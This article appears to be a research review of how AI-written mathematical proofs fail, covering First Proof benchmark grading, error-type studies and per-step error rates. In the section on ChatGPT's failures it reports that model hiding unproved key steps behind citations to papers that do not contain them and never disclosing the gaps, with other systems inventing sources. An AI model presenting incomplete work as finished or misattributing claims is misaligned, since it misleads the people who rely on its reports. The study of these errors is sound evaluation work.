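In May and June, the organisers ran every system themselves, with no human input after the start. OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, with one prompt for each problem. The other three entries were harnesses built by academic teams. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and the Moonshot harness from UCLA both relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro. ProofCouncil returned nothing for Problem 6 because of repeated errors from OpenAI's servers, so the four systems produced 39 proofs in total.

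The editors gave the proofs random animal names, such as Ocelot and Marmot, and thirty specialists met at Harvard for two days to grade them. These are the editors' final decisions, counted from the problem-by-problem results of Abouzaid and colleagues:

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
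| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

The first two verdicts counted as a pass, so 17 of the 39 proofs passed, covering seven of the ten problems. A proof failed if its correction would need review. The editors added that a comprehensible and correct proof could not rank below minor revisions, however bad its citations or prose.

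Because of that addition, "minor revisions" is easy to misread as "small mathematical errors". Two proofs of Problem 1 got this verdict because they failed to cite earlier work by Turetsky and others that used very similar arguments. The editors' summaries of all twelve proofs in the category focus on citations, notation and exposition, and none describes a mathematical error that threatens the result. Individual referees may have marked small slips in their detailed comments. Still, most of the proofs were either sound or missing something essential, and the gaps referees found at the hardest steps were rarely small.

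### Where ChatGPT's proofs failed

According to Abouzaid and colleagues, the proofs that glossed over their hardest steps sometimes attributed a key claim to "standard arguments" or cited papers that did not contain it. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's failures on Problems 3, 4, 5, 8 and 10 closely fit this description, as it left the crucial step to the existing literature each time.

Problem 3 is the easiest to state. Take nonnegative weights w₁, ..., w_m that add up to 1, and independent random variables v₁, ..., v_m, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The weighted sum has mean p. For which p is it true, whatever the weights, that

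$$\Pr\Big[\sum_i w_i v_i \ge p\Big] \ge p\,?$$

Simple examples show that the inequality fails for every p above 1/3 except 1/2 and 1. With two equal weights and p strictly between 1/2 and 1, the sum reaches p only if both variables equal 1, which has probability p², less than p. With three equal weights and p strictly between 1/3 and 1/2, at least two variables must equal 1, which has probability 3p² − 2p³, also less than p. The inequality holds at 1/2 by symmetry and trivially at 1, so the difficult range is p ≤ 1/3.

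Even Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who posed the problem, had proved the inequality only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, though they expected it to hold up to 1/3. Their proof connected the question to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, an almost 40-year-old statement about how many subsets of a list of numbers have a nonnegative sum. They suspected that proving the inequality for the whole range might be about as hard as settling that conjecture.

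ChatGPT's argument covered the whole range with two lemmas. One compares a sum with arbitrary weights to an average with equal weights, which follows a binomial distribution. The other bounds the chance that a binomial variable reaches its mean. Given both lemmas, the rest of the proof is short and appears correct. The proof cites a source for each lemma, but neither source contains the lemma it is cited for. The referees noted that even a weaker version of the comparison lemma, with ≥ in place of >, would imply a form of a conjecture by Csóka that was still open. The UCLA harness relied on a similar pair of lemmas, and its referees found an explicit counterexample to the comparison lemma.

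How easily a reader spots this gap depends heavily on whether they know the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture. Someone who does will distrust any short proof for the whole range and go straight to the lemmas. To anyone else, a comparison lemma with a citation looks like the most routine part of the proof.

The error in Problem 5 looks smaller in the written proof. The problem concerns a randomly shaken string, fixed at both ends, with an extra push wherever its height is zero. An invariant measure is a probability distribution over the string's possible shapes that the motion leaves unchanged. The task is to decide whether there can be more than one, and the correct answer is no.

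ChatGPT started from a known invariant measure, μ. It then claimed that, whatever its starting shape, the string has no chance of entering any set of shapes that has probability zero under μ. This would rule out a second invariant measure concentrated on such a set. But the theorem it cited guarantees this only for almost every starting shape, meaning all except a set with probability zero under μ. A second invariant measure could be concentrated on exactly those exceptions.

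This matters, for example, in a system with two states, A and B, that always stays where it starts. Let μ put all its probability on A. The system never reaches B from A, so the property holds from A, and therefore from almost every start, because μ gives B probability zero. But the distribution that puts all its probability on B is also invariant, so uniqueness fails even though the weaker property holds.

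The error is a single word in a citation, "every" instead of "almost every", and ChatGPT's write-up described the stronger property as the "key point". Abouzaid and colleagues say a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate, which makes it the clearest example of a subtle gap in the batch. All three referees recommended rejection.

ProofCouncil solved the same problem using mostly the same underlying model. It derived a new estimate for the effect of the push at zero, proved the kind of absolute continuity it needed, which ChatGPT had taken from a citation, and used that to prove uniqueness. Its referees judged the proof novel and essentially flawless. The run cost $313, compared with $11 for ChatGPT alone.

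In Problem 4, ChatGPT quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the statement it had to prove and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of a paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. The paper exists, but its Proposition 9.1 is a different result. Gemini 2.5 Pro had done much the same with the cupcake problem a year earlier, but its source was invented, so a search would have exposed the error. Catching ChatGPT's error requires opening the paper and checking the proposition.

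### The influence of the problems and the prompt

First Proof's choice of problems partly explains why the failures came at the hardest step. The organisers asked for problems that need a nonstandard insight but have a short proof. In April, First Proof tested them on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, and none of these models solved any of the ten that made the final set. A model that can do all the routine mathematics but lacks the unusual idea will fail at the step that needs it.

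The ProofCouncil team's own investigation of the three unsolved problems fits this explanation. Team member Johannes Schmitt said that in some cases the systems lacked one more unexpected idea from the human solution, and in others they had the right overall approach but couldn't carry out all the details (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*).

Problem selection doesn't explain why a model conceals the gap. ProofCouncil's attempt at Problem 4 made some progress and included a clear statement that the result had not been proved. The UCLA harness's output for Problem 5 also included an acknowledgment that the proof was incomplete. The editors mention no such acknowledgment in any of ChatGPT's five failures. OpenAI's prompt may have contributed, because it invited "careful citations" as an alternative to proofs of intermediate statements and told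 the model not to return "until a complete proof is achieved". A model following those instructions could cite a source for a key lemma it can't prove instead of disclosing the gap.

There were also plenty of blatant errors on the same problems, mostly from Momus. It tried to prove the wrong answers to Problems 1 and 8. In Problem 10, it invented a definition of the central concept and cited a paper written before the concept existed in the required generality. On the first page of its attempt at Problem 4, it stated two inequalities that fail a one-line check, because doubling every length multiplies the left side of each by 16 and the right side by 32.

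In some ways this contrast is better evidence than a comparison across years, because ChatGPT and Momus faced the same problems under the same blind grading. Momus's base model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, can reasonably be called the weaker one, since it had also trailed GPT-5.5 on the 2026 USAMO. Momus more often made errors that a specialist could see quickly, while spotting ChatGPT's errors usually required knowledge of the cited literature. But the Princeton team reported that timeouts or similar faults had corrupted at least four of Momus's calls, which may explain some of its worst output.

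### Citation faults in the second batch

Referees flagged citation problems in 23 of the 39 proofs. Counting the theorem ChatGPT invented in Problem 4, the total is at least 24. Harnesses that tried to check their references also had these problems. The faults were of two kinds, with very different consequences. Fifteen proofs failed to cite a work they should have cited, and thirteen had a citation that was wrong, irrelevant or invented. Four of these proofs had both faults.

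Ten of the fifteen proofs with missing citations passed. Three systems solved Problem 2 by adapting Richard Schwartz's published solution of a similar problem about paper Möbius bands. ProofCouncil's proof followed Schwartz's paper line by line in places and kept its terminology and labels without citing it. The referees regarded this as plagiarism by human standards, but the mathematics was correct.

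Ten of the thirteen proofs with wrong citations failed, often because the citation replaced a necessary argument. A referee with little time could therefore reasonably start by checking the references at the key claims.

The word "standard" was a less reliable clue, because only a reader who knows the field can tell whether it hides a gap. In Problem 9, ProofCouncil called some results from recent papers standard, but the results were true and its proof passed. In Problem 8, which asks whether a symmetry of a matroid (a structure that generalises linear independence) extends to a larger space, ChatGPT devoted many lines to easy material. It then covered the crucial step with a vague paragraph about standard arguments and several references to important but irrelevant works.

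An uneven level of detail doesn't prove that a proof is wrong, since it appears in correct proofs as well as incorrect ones. All four proofs of Problem 7 passed, although they explained standard facts at more length than necessary and omitted some less standard arguments.

### Disagreements and difficult reading

According to the editors' summaries, the referees seldom disagreed about whether a serious gap existed, but they did disagree about how much it mattered. ProofCouncil's proof of Problem 8 included the claim that a certain equation describes a flag of valuated matroids. It cited two sources for this, but one proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof. They came up with some ideas, agreed that a full proof would take substantial work, and debated whether to reject the submission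 or ask for major revisions. The editors rejected it.

ChatGPT's proof of Problem 10 was also borderline. One referee placed it between major revisions and rejection because it cited a paper for the main technical result without explaining how to apply it. The referee wrote that the approach works but that applying the paper is neither obvious nor routine. The proof's verdict was major revisions. The two cases look much alike. In both, the key claim is plausible, but the citation doesn't establish it and real work remains. Counts of fatal and repairable errors based on these verdicts will therefore reflect some arbitrary decisions.

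The referees disagreed less sharply about correct proofs. One considered ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 1 essentially flawless, while another asked for minor revisions. Both thought the mathematics was correct, but the first noticed that a summary in the middle of the proof described the strategy misleadingly, and perhaps falsely, so a reader who relied on it would have looked for the wrong argument.

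We can't infer from the referees' broad agreement how many errors they all missed. They worked in the same place and could ask one another mathematical questions, though only for clarification. Two or three people may also overlook the same step for the same reason, especially when it is hard to spot in the writing.

The proofs were often hard to read even when the mathematics was sound. A referee found the UCLA proof of Problem 6 technically flawless but warned that its interleaved, unmotivated arguments were "quite difficult to check line-by-line". In Problem 7, ChatGPT never stated which framework it was using to compute homology, apart from one passing use of "cellular". None of the proofs of Problems 2 and 7 had a figure, although mathematicians in both fields expect figures. One referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to rewrite ProofCouncil's proof of Problem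 10 properly.

Referees also spent time on steps that only looked like gaps. One step in the UCLA proof of Problem 2 looked unclear until further analysis showed that it followed immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks. False alarms like this make subtle gaps slower to find, because the referee has to rework both kinds of step to tell them apart. Harvard FAS reported that Abouzaid counted the difficulty of checking the solutions among the main findings of the second batch.

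### The third batch

In October, First Proof tested five systems on ten new problems. Referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so their scores distinguished a well-written proof with a gap from a correct proof that failed to credit its sources.

The new penalty for wrong answers changed the incentive to submit. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a correctness scale from −1 to 1, on which an average of at least 0.5 counts as correct and not submitting scores 0. If a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1, a system that is right with probability q can expect q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 points from submitting, so it gains only when q exceeds one half.

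| System | Main model | Submitted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with others | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 10 | 0 |

Siege, a harness supplied by Anthropic, was the only system to withhold answers. It withheld five and submitted five, two of which still fell short. The penalty therefore didn't produce reliable self-assessment, though it may have kept some bad proofs from the referees. It also reduced the evidence available, since nobody can classify any errors in the withheld proofs.

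Every problem was solved by at least one system, if citations and exposition are set aside. Jiang and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra missed three problems, nicknamed flow entropy, Tyurin mirrors and Darcy minimax, all of which ProofCouncil solved. ProofCouncil missed only geodesic boundaries, for which Astra on its own averaged 0.67, so at least one referee did not give Astra's proof full marks.

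The correctness scores show which proofs fell short, but not whether the cause was a false lemma, an unsupported citation or a cruder error. The two best systems produced only four failed proofs between them, too few for a useful breakdown. MerLean and Siege add eight more. First Proof has published the referee reports for both batches, so someone could compare these twelve failures with the 22 from June by type of error and how easy it was to spot.

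All ten of Humanize's proofs contained major errors. First Proof reports that reviewers found the system generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. Proofs by a model that anyone can download therefore still contain many serious errors, even if the errors of the strongest closed models have become subtler.

Citations improved in the third batch but were still not good. The figures below compare the proofs in which referees flagged no citation fault in June with those whose citations they judged adequate in October.

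| | Second batch: no fault flagged | Third batch: citations adequate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model on its own | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| ProofCouncil | 3 of 9 | 7 of 10 |

The two standards aren't identical, and a referee might have let a small omission pass in October that referees would have flagged in June. Web search may also have helped, since GPT-6 Astra and ProofCouncil both had it enabled. But the improvement is similar for both entries, and First Proof's organisers concluded that frontier models cited the literature substantially better than before.

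Some of the remaining faults were in correct proofs. GPT-6 Astra had seven correct solutions but only four with adequate citations, so at least three correct solutions had inadequate citations. The published totals don't separate omissions from false support for key claims, and only a fall in false support would make the proofs safer to rely on. Exposition also remained weak. About a third of ProofCouncil's proofs received negative average scores for exposition, even though nine of its ten proofs were correct.

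### Comparing the batches

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved five of the ten problems correctly, and GPT-6 Astra solved seven. This is probably progress, but ten problems are too few to establish it. A system with a constant 60% chance of solving each problem would solve five or fewer about 37% of the time and seven or more about 38% of the time.

First Proof reports that ProofCouncil gave two more correct answers than in June, but the June report lists six passes, which makes the gain three. The gain is two only if ProofCouncil would have solved Problem 6 had the server not failed. Abouzaid and colleagues thought this plausible, because ChatGPT alone had solved that problem and ProofCouncil had done at least as well as ChatGPT on every other one.

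The problems may not have been equally hard. First Proof allowed longer human proofs in October, but length is a poor measure of difficulty. Lauren Williams, another organiser, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems of the second batch weren't necessarily harder than the others but tended to be further from the existing literature. The same model would probably produce more correct proofs, more uncredited borrowing and fewer invented lemmas on a batch with more problems close to published work.

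Unlike most journal referees, First Proof's referees were also judging proofs of problems that already had a human proof, and several of the second-batch reports compare the submissions with it. A referee who knows the key idea in the human proof can look for it in the model's version and notice if the model has replaced it with a citation. Someone reading a model's proof of an open problem has no human proof to compare it with, so readers probably catch gaps like those in Problems 3 and 5 less often outside First Proof.

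## Studies that sort proof errors by type

If blatant errors have become rarer faster than subtle ones, counts of error types should show at least some sign of it. Several studies have published such counts since 2025, but none records how hard each error is to spot. The most useful comparisons come from studies in which the same grader used the same labels for an older and a newer model on the same problems.

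### Ten error types on 200 problems

*Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the largest count, covering 2,000 proofs. Ten models, ranging from o1 to the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, each made one attempt at 200 problems, of which 52 were at middle-school, 88 at high-school and 60 at undergraduate level. The May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro graded every proof, judged 1,418 wrong and gave each of those at least one error label.

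| Type | What goes wrong | Average share of wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete proof | An essential part is missing, such as one direction of an equivalence | 54% |
| Logic violation | A single deduction breaks a rule of logic or algebra | 44% |
| Vague argument | Intuition, a picture or the word "obvious" replaces a reason | 32% |
| Hidden assumption | The proof uses a theorem without establishing its conditions | 28% |
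| Invalid construction | The proof introduces an object that can't exist or lacks the required properties | 8% |
| Overgeneralisation | A few cases stand in for all | 7% |
| Boundary neglect | The proof ignores endpoints or limiting cases | 7% |
| Circular reasoning | The proof assumes its conclusion | 5% |
| Transformation error | The proof replaces the goal with a weaker or different statement | 3% |
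| Wrong division | The cases overlap or leave something out | 1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a proof can have several faults. A further 13% of wrong proofs had a fault outside the ten types.

The paper's example of circular reasoning is somewhat ambiguous, even though this should be the most blatant error type in the table. The problem is to prove that AB + BC > AC in any triangle ABC. Gemini 2.5 Pro argued that the straight segment AC is the shortest path from A to C, so the detour through B must be longer. The LLM grader called this circular because the claim that a straight line is the shortest path is often proved from the triangle inequality.

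Euclid's proof avoids the problem. Extend AB beyond B to a point D with BD = BC. Triangle BCD then has equal angles at C and D. Angle ACD is larger than angle BCD, so it is also larger than the angle at D. The larger angle faces the longer side, so AD > AC. Since AD = AB + BC, it follows that AB + BC > AC.

A geometry teacher would probably object to Gemini's version immediately, while most other readers would accept it as common sense. It would even be valid if the shortest-path property were an axiom, as it was for Archimedes. The label therefore depends on what the grader thinks a proof may assume.

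Guo and colleagues tested their grader by having humans mark 240 of the proofs as right or wrong. The Matthews correlation between the human and model verdicts, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, was 0.88 overall and 0.72 for the original DeepSeek-R1. This is good agreement, but the test covered only the verdicts, not the error types. In an earlier version of the paper, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) traced the disagreements to the grader's strictness. For instance, it marked proofs as incomplete for using a correct theorem it did not recognize. Some of the "incomplete proofs" at the top of the table are therefore probably fine.

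### How the mix differs between models

Two pairs of models in this study allow a direct comparison over time, because each pair comes from one company and the same grader marked their proofs of the same problems. The counts below are approximate because they come from multiplying the published shares by the number of wrong proofs.

| Proofs with the fault, out of 200 | o1 | o3 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 |
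|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged wrong | 172 | 135 | 172 | 126 |
| Incomplete proof | 110 | 41 | 115 | 63 |
| Vague argument | 95 | 24 | 100 | 37 |
| Logic violation | 60 | 86 | 69 | 42 |
| Hidden assumption | 41 | 34 | 57 | 38 |
| Overgeneralisation | 9 | 4 | 17 | 21 |
| Circular reasoning | 14 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

From o1 to o3, the errors of OpenAI's models changed in type as well as in number. Vague arguments fell by three quarters, while logic violations rose by more than 40%. One plausible reason is that o3 wrote out steps that o1 would have asserted without proof, and got many of them wrong. If so, o3's errors were harder to see than o1's, because a reader can notice the word "obvious" without doing any mathematics but has to check a written-out deduction to find that it is false.

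DeepSeek's models don't show the same pattern. Logic violations fell along with nearly every other fault in the table, and only overgeneralisation, which is usually blatant, became more common. Circular reasoning went from 8% to 6% of wrong proofs for OpenAI's models and stayed at 4% for DeepSeek's. If blatant errors in general had been disappearing faster than the rest, circular reasoning's share should have dropped more clearly, though the counts are small.

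Guo and colleagues describe the models' error profiles as strikingly similar. That is fair for the most common error types, which are the same four almost everywhere, but it leaves out the difference between o1 and o3. They also write that the failures of the newest models "have evolved into the subtle logical inconsistencies" that their method is meant to detect. This is an impression rather than a result, because none of their ten labels measures subtlety.

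Guo and colleagues asked three models to revise their proofs, argue rigorously and prove any nontrivial theorem they used. The share of correct proofs rose from 24.5% to 28% for ByteDance's Doubao 1.5, but fell from 21% to 20.5% for o4-mini and from 37% to 32.5% for the May version of DeepSeek-R1. If the models had left passages vague only as a matter of style, and could easily have supplied the missing arguments, the scores should have risen by much more.

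Comparing a strong and a weak model from the same period is a partial substitute for comparing generations. Kong and colleagues did this with 245 problems from university courses, textbooks, doctoral qualifying exams and a student contest. GPT-5.5 failed 94 times and Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a much smaller open model, failed 177 times. Each failure has one label.

| Error | Intern-S2-Preview-35B | GPT-5.5 |
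|---|---|---|
| Misjudges whether the statement is true, or what to prove | 36 | 27 |
| Misreads the problem | 12 | 14 |
| Adds an unjustified assumption | 16 | 10 |
| Misapplies a theorem | 1 | 2 |
| Makes an unjustified logical leap | 41 | 13 |
| States a false mathematical fact | 18 | 8 |
| Reasons in a circle | 11 | 4 |
| Miscalculates | 11 | 1 |
| Leaves the argument incomplete | 10 | 1 |
| Refers to the wrong earlier step | 8 | 1 |
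| Other | 13 | 13 |

These numbers are evidence against a shift towards subtle gaps. Unjustified leaps, the type closest to what referees complained about in First Proof, fell by about two thirds between the weaker and the stronger model, as did circular arguments. GPT-5.5's largest remaining category is proofs that go in the wrong direction from the start. In one example, a model declares a true proposition false and tries to construct a counterexample, an error that a grader with a reference solution can see at once.

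The list of GPT-5.5's failures is probably less reliable than the list for the weaker model. An automatic verifier decided which proofs had failed, and Kong and colleagues don't say who or what then sorted the errors. On a held-out set, the verifier accepted 79.4% of valid proofs and rejected 85% of invalid ones. If v is the true share of valid proofs, it would therefore accept a share

$$0.794\,v + 0.15\,(1-v).$$

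If each problem had one attempt, the verifier accepted 151 of GPT-5.5's 245 proofs (61.6%), which gives v ≈ 72%. About 37 of the 94 rejected proofs would then be valid. The same calculation for Intern-S2-Preview gives about 10 of 177. The real numbers are probably lower, because the held-out proofs came from a set chosen to be hard to judge. Still, a better model writes more valid proofs, so the grader's mistakes make up a larger share of the errors attributed to the model.

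### Research problems marked by their authors

In *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), models answer problems contributed by research mathematicians, and can use web search and mathematical software. The mathematician who contributed a problem also grades the answers to it, without knowing which model wrote them. The grader scores each answer from 0 to 3 and can mark four kinds of mistake: incorrect logic, invented theorems or papers, calculation errors, and fundamental misunderstandings of a concept.

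The first version of the paper, from September 2025, had 39 problems, and GPT-5 did best, completely solving 22% of them. By July 2026 there were 77 problems, and GPT-5.4 led with 49%. Claude Opus 4.1 made logical errors in nearly 80% of its answers in the first version, while Claude Opus 4.6 made them in 40% in the latest one. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented results in half of its answers in 2025. In the latest version, every type of error except logical errors stays well below 20%.

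Of all the counts by type, these best support the idea that blatant errors fell faster. Invented results, which a search can often expose, seem to have dropped by more than half, while logical errors halved and remain the most common error. But the figures for invented results come from different companies' models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was singled out in 2025 for having so many.

Logical errors may also have become less common even among the answers in which Claude failed to solve the problem. Opus 4.6 completely solved 32% of the problems. If none of those solutions contained a logical error, about 59% of its other answers did (40 out of 68). Nearly 80% of all Opus 4.1's answers contained a logical error, so on the same assumption, the share among its unsuccessful answers was at least that high. It is less clear what went wrong in the remaining 41% of Opus 4.6's unsuccessful answers. Graders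 have no box for a missing argument, so they might mark an unproved key claim as incorrect logic, or leave all the boxes empty because nothing in the answer is false. If newer models omit crucial steps more often and state falsehoods less often, the number of marked errors could fall without a matching gain in the proofs' reliability.

Graders also disagree about these marks. Schmitt and colleagues had several people grade the same answers to 43 questions. Across 144 pairwise comparisons, the graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 74.4% on invented facts and 66.7% on incorrect logic. Agreement of 66.7% is not much better than chance, since two people who each marked 40% of the answers at random would agree 52% of the time. Random disagreement would tend to obscure a fall from 80% to 40%. However, a change in how strict the graders were could produce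 such a fall, and the two versions had different problems and therefore partly different graders.

In an example of a logical error from the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked to find a formula for N_g, the number of stable graphs (a kind of labelled network used in algebraic geometry) of genus g with exactly three edges. It correctly calculated N₂ = 2, N₃ = 9 and N₄ = 21, then wrote that this implied a quadratic formula. Anyone who checks that step will see the error, because some polynomial of degree at most two passes through any three such points, so three values are no evidence for a quadratic. The quadratic that fits these values gives N₅ = 38, but the true number is 34, and N_g grows like g³/9.

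Other errors were better concealed, and research-level proofs, like olympiad ones, already had subtle gaps in 2025. In the first version of the paper, Schmitt and colleagues wrote that models were "quite economical with their mistakes". A typical wrong answer added a single simplifying assumption or false claim, often presented as a well-known result, that made the problem much easier. Different models sometimes took the same shortcut, so a user who compared their answers might take the agreement as confirmation. First Proof's referees made very similar complaints in 2026.

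*IMProofBench* could become the cross-generation record that is otherwise missing, but its authors don't plan to run older models on new questions, and graders may not have time to mark newer models on old ones. Schmitt and colleagues fill the gaps in the scores with a statistical model. It gives each language model m an ability θ_m and a set of thresholds τ for reaching each score, and gives each question q a difficulty b_q. The probability that model m scores k out of 3 is then

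$$\Pr(X_{mq}=k)\propto \exp\Big(\sum_{s=1}^{k}(\theta_m-b_q-\tau_{m,s})\Big).$$

A high score is more likely when the model's ability is higher and the question's difficulty is lower. The team fits the ability and difficulty values to the existing scores, then replaces each missing score with its expected value. This makes the overall scores comparable, but it doesn't estimate which errors an old model would have made on a new question.

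### Unproved claims and checked citations

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee propose a smaller set of error types for research-level proofs. They derived the set from the organisers' comments on early failures in First Proof's first batch.

| Type | Example from First Proof | How a reader could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Citation fabrication | Lemmas credited to a work by Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel that do not exist | Look up the source |
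| Premise smuggling | A false key claim introduced as a fundamental result | Know the result or try to prove it |
| Silent reformulation | A solution that uses the target probabilities, which the problem rules out | Compare the solution with the question |
| Local-to-global gap | A surface smoothed near each corner, with no check that the pieces fit together | Notice that the compatibility argument is missing |

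These types tell us more than most of the others about how easy an error is to spot. Looking up a source takes little mathematical skill, as does comparing the solution with the question in simple cases. It usually takes an expert to spot premise smuggling and local-to-global gaps.

The example of premise smuggling is a problem that asks whether a certain probability distribution from quantum field theory is equivalent to a shifted copy of itself. Two distributions are equivalent if they assign probability zero to the same events, and mutually singular if each is concentrated on a set that has probability zero under the other. The distribution and its shifted copy are mutually singular. The model began by claiming that the distribution was equivalent to a simpler, well-understood one, which is false in three dimensions. It then reached the wrong answer through valid deductions from that claim,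 so checking those deductions would not reveal the error.

The audit that found an unproved key claim in each of eight Gemini 2.5 Flash proofs did not confirm any fabricated citations, but this is weak evidence that such proofs rarely contain them. The automatic check matched 16 of the 22 citations to papers and left six unresolved. A match required only a shared author surname or half the words of a title, and one citation in representation theory was matched to a paper on gravitational waves. Even if none of the eight proofs contained a fabricated citation, the sample is so small that the share of such proofs with at least one could be as high as 31% (the one-sided 95% confidence limit).

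All five sentences that the phrase-based detector flagged contained unproved key claims, but a detector that was right only 55% of the time would still get five out of five about one time in twenty. The phrase-based detector found half of the flawed proofs, and that rate is just as uncertain. The eight proofs also aren't independent, because they address only three problems. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee chose those problems partly because the organisers' comments had already identified fabricated citations or smuggled premises in the proofs. One person audited the proofs, and no second reader checked the judgements.

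First Proof's organisers found fabricated citations in proofs by stronger systems, whereas Flash mostly cited real papers. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee suggest that a larger model may try to cite a specific result and invent one when nothing fits, while a smaller model just asserts the claim. They acknowledge that their choice of problems could explain the difference equally well.

### Errors per step and errors per proof

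Formal logic removes the disagreement between graders. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 models on ProofGrid, a set of tasks in simple formal languages. In one task, models fill the gaps in 200 proofs, and a program checks the result. The program repairs minor slips, such as missing brackets, and reports the first error it can't repair.

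The weakest models, such as GPT-4o, mostly fail on syntax. They write things the language doesn't allow, such as "AND ALSO" for "&". Mid-strength models make both syntax and logic errors, and the strongest fail mainly on logic or structure. GPT-5.2 had no unrepaired syntax errors.

These shares can misleadingly suggest a shift from crude to sophisticated errors, as the repaired slips show. For every 100 lines that GPT-4o wrote, the program repaired 29.28 syntax errors and 0.34 semantic ones (errors in what a line means or claims). For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 0.12 and 0.37. The semantic share rose from about 1% to 76%, yet the semantic rate hardly changed. Even these rates understate GPT-4o's semantic errors, because the checker often stops at a syntax error before it reaches the reasoning. Arkoudas and Batzoglou observed that the weaker models' proofs usually had logical errors as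 well, which a count of first errors leaves out.

ProofGrid also measures the chance of an error at each step, which Arkoudas and Batzoglou put at 3.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.7% for Gemini 3.1, 7.6% for GPT-5.2 and 52% for DeepSeek-3.1. If each step goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others, a proof of n steps is free of errors with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so even the lower rates of the first three models make an error likely in a long proof.

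| Model | Error rate per step | 10 steps without error | 20 steps without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.9% | 67% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 5.7% | 56% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.6% | 45% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 52% | Under 0.1% | Practically 0% |

The last two columns are illustrations, not test results, since real errors cluster at hard steps. But they show why a model can improve a lot while failing about as often. If its error rate per step halves and its proofs become twice as long, the share of flawed proofs stays almost the same, but a reader gets through about twice as much correct text, on average, before reaching the first error. Someone who moves from reading olympiad solutions to long research proofs could therefore think errors have become subtler, even if each false step is as obvious as before.

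Steps in a prose proof are harder to count, because one sentence may contain a definition or half a theorem. A rougher measure is the position of the first error, which *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (2026) records as a percentage of the proof's length. Comparing old and new models this way on the same problems would show whether the first error now comes later, without requiring agreement on how to classify errors.

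### Why the counts don't form one trend

Each study labels unproved key claims differently. This makes it hard to track them from earlier studies to later ones, though they are the natural kind of error to use for a trend.

| Study | Likely label for an unproved key claim | Who assigns it | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Vague argument or incomplete proof | An LLM grader | One or more types per wrong proof |
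| Schmitt and colleagues | Incorrect logic, or no mark | The problem's author | Four possible marks per answer |
| Kong and colleagues | Unjustified leap or incomplete argument | Not stated | One type per failed proof |
| Banerjee and Bhattacharjee | Premise smuggling | One human reader | Proofs with at least one case |
| Arkoudas and Batzoglou | Logic error | A program | The first error that can't be repaired |

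Petrov and colleagues, in their study of the USAMO, would have called this error a logic error or an assumption error, so the figures for "logic" in these studies are not comparable. The meaning of "incomplete" also varies. In *MA-ProofBench* (2026), which tests formal proofs in Lean, a proof is incomplete if it leaves a goal unresolved or contains "sorry", Lean's marker for a missing step. On the harder problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed mostly in this way. A missing step marked "sorry" is easy to see, but an incomplete prose proof may look finished.

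Circular reasoning is the error type defined most consistently across studies. It accounts for an average of 5% of wrong proofs in Guo and colleagues' tests of models from 2024 and 2025, and for 4% of GPT-5.5's failures in Kong and colleagues' tests in 2026. The similar shares are weak evidence at best that errors have become rarer without changing in type, because GPT-5.5 produced only four circular proofs and the two studies used different problems and graders. Guo and colleagues also allowed several labels per proof, while Kong and colleagues allowed only one, so the 4% figure would probably be higher under the first system.

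The prompt can also change the mix of errors that the same model makes. In the path-planning study, general advice to reason step by step reduced logical errors somewhat but led to more invented facts. Supplying relevant lemmas written by researchers sharply reduced both. A trend across studies that used different prompts would therefore partly reflect the differences in prompts.

Comparisons within a single study avoid most of these problems, but they cover too little time. Guo and colleagues sort errors by type only for models up to June 2025, Kong and colleagues compare two models from 2026, and the two versions of *IMProofBench* use different sets of problems. None of these studies tracks error types on the same problems from 2024 to 2026. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which isn't about proofs, shows what such a study could look like. It groups the failures of successive OpenAI and Mistral models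 by similarity, then separates the groups that contain only older models' failures from those that still include newer models' failures.

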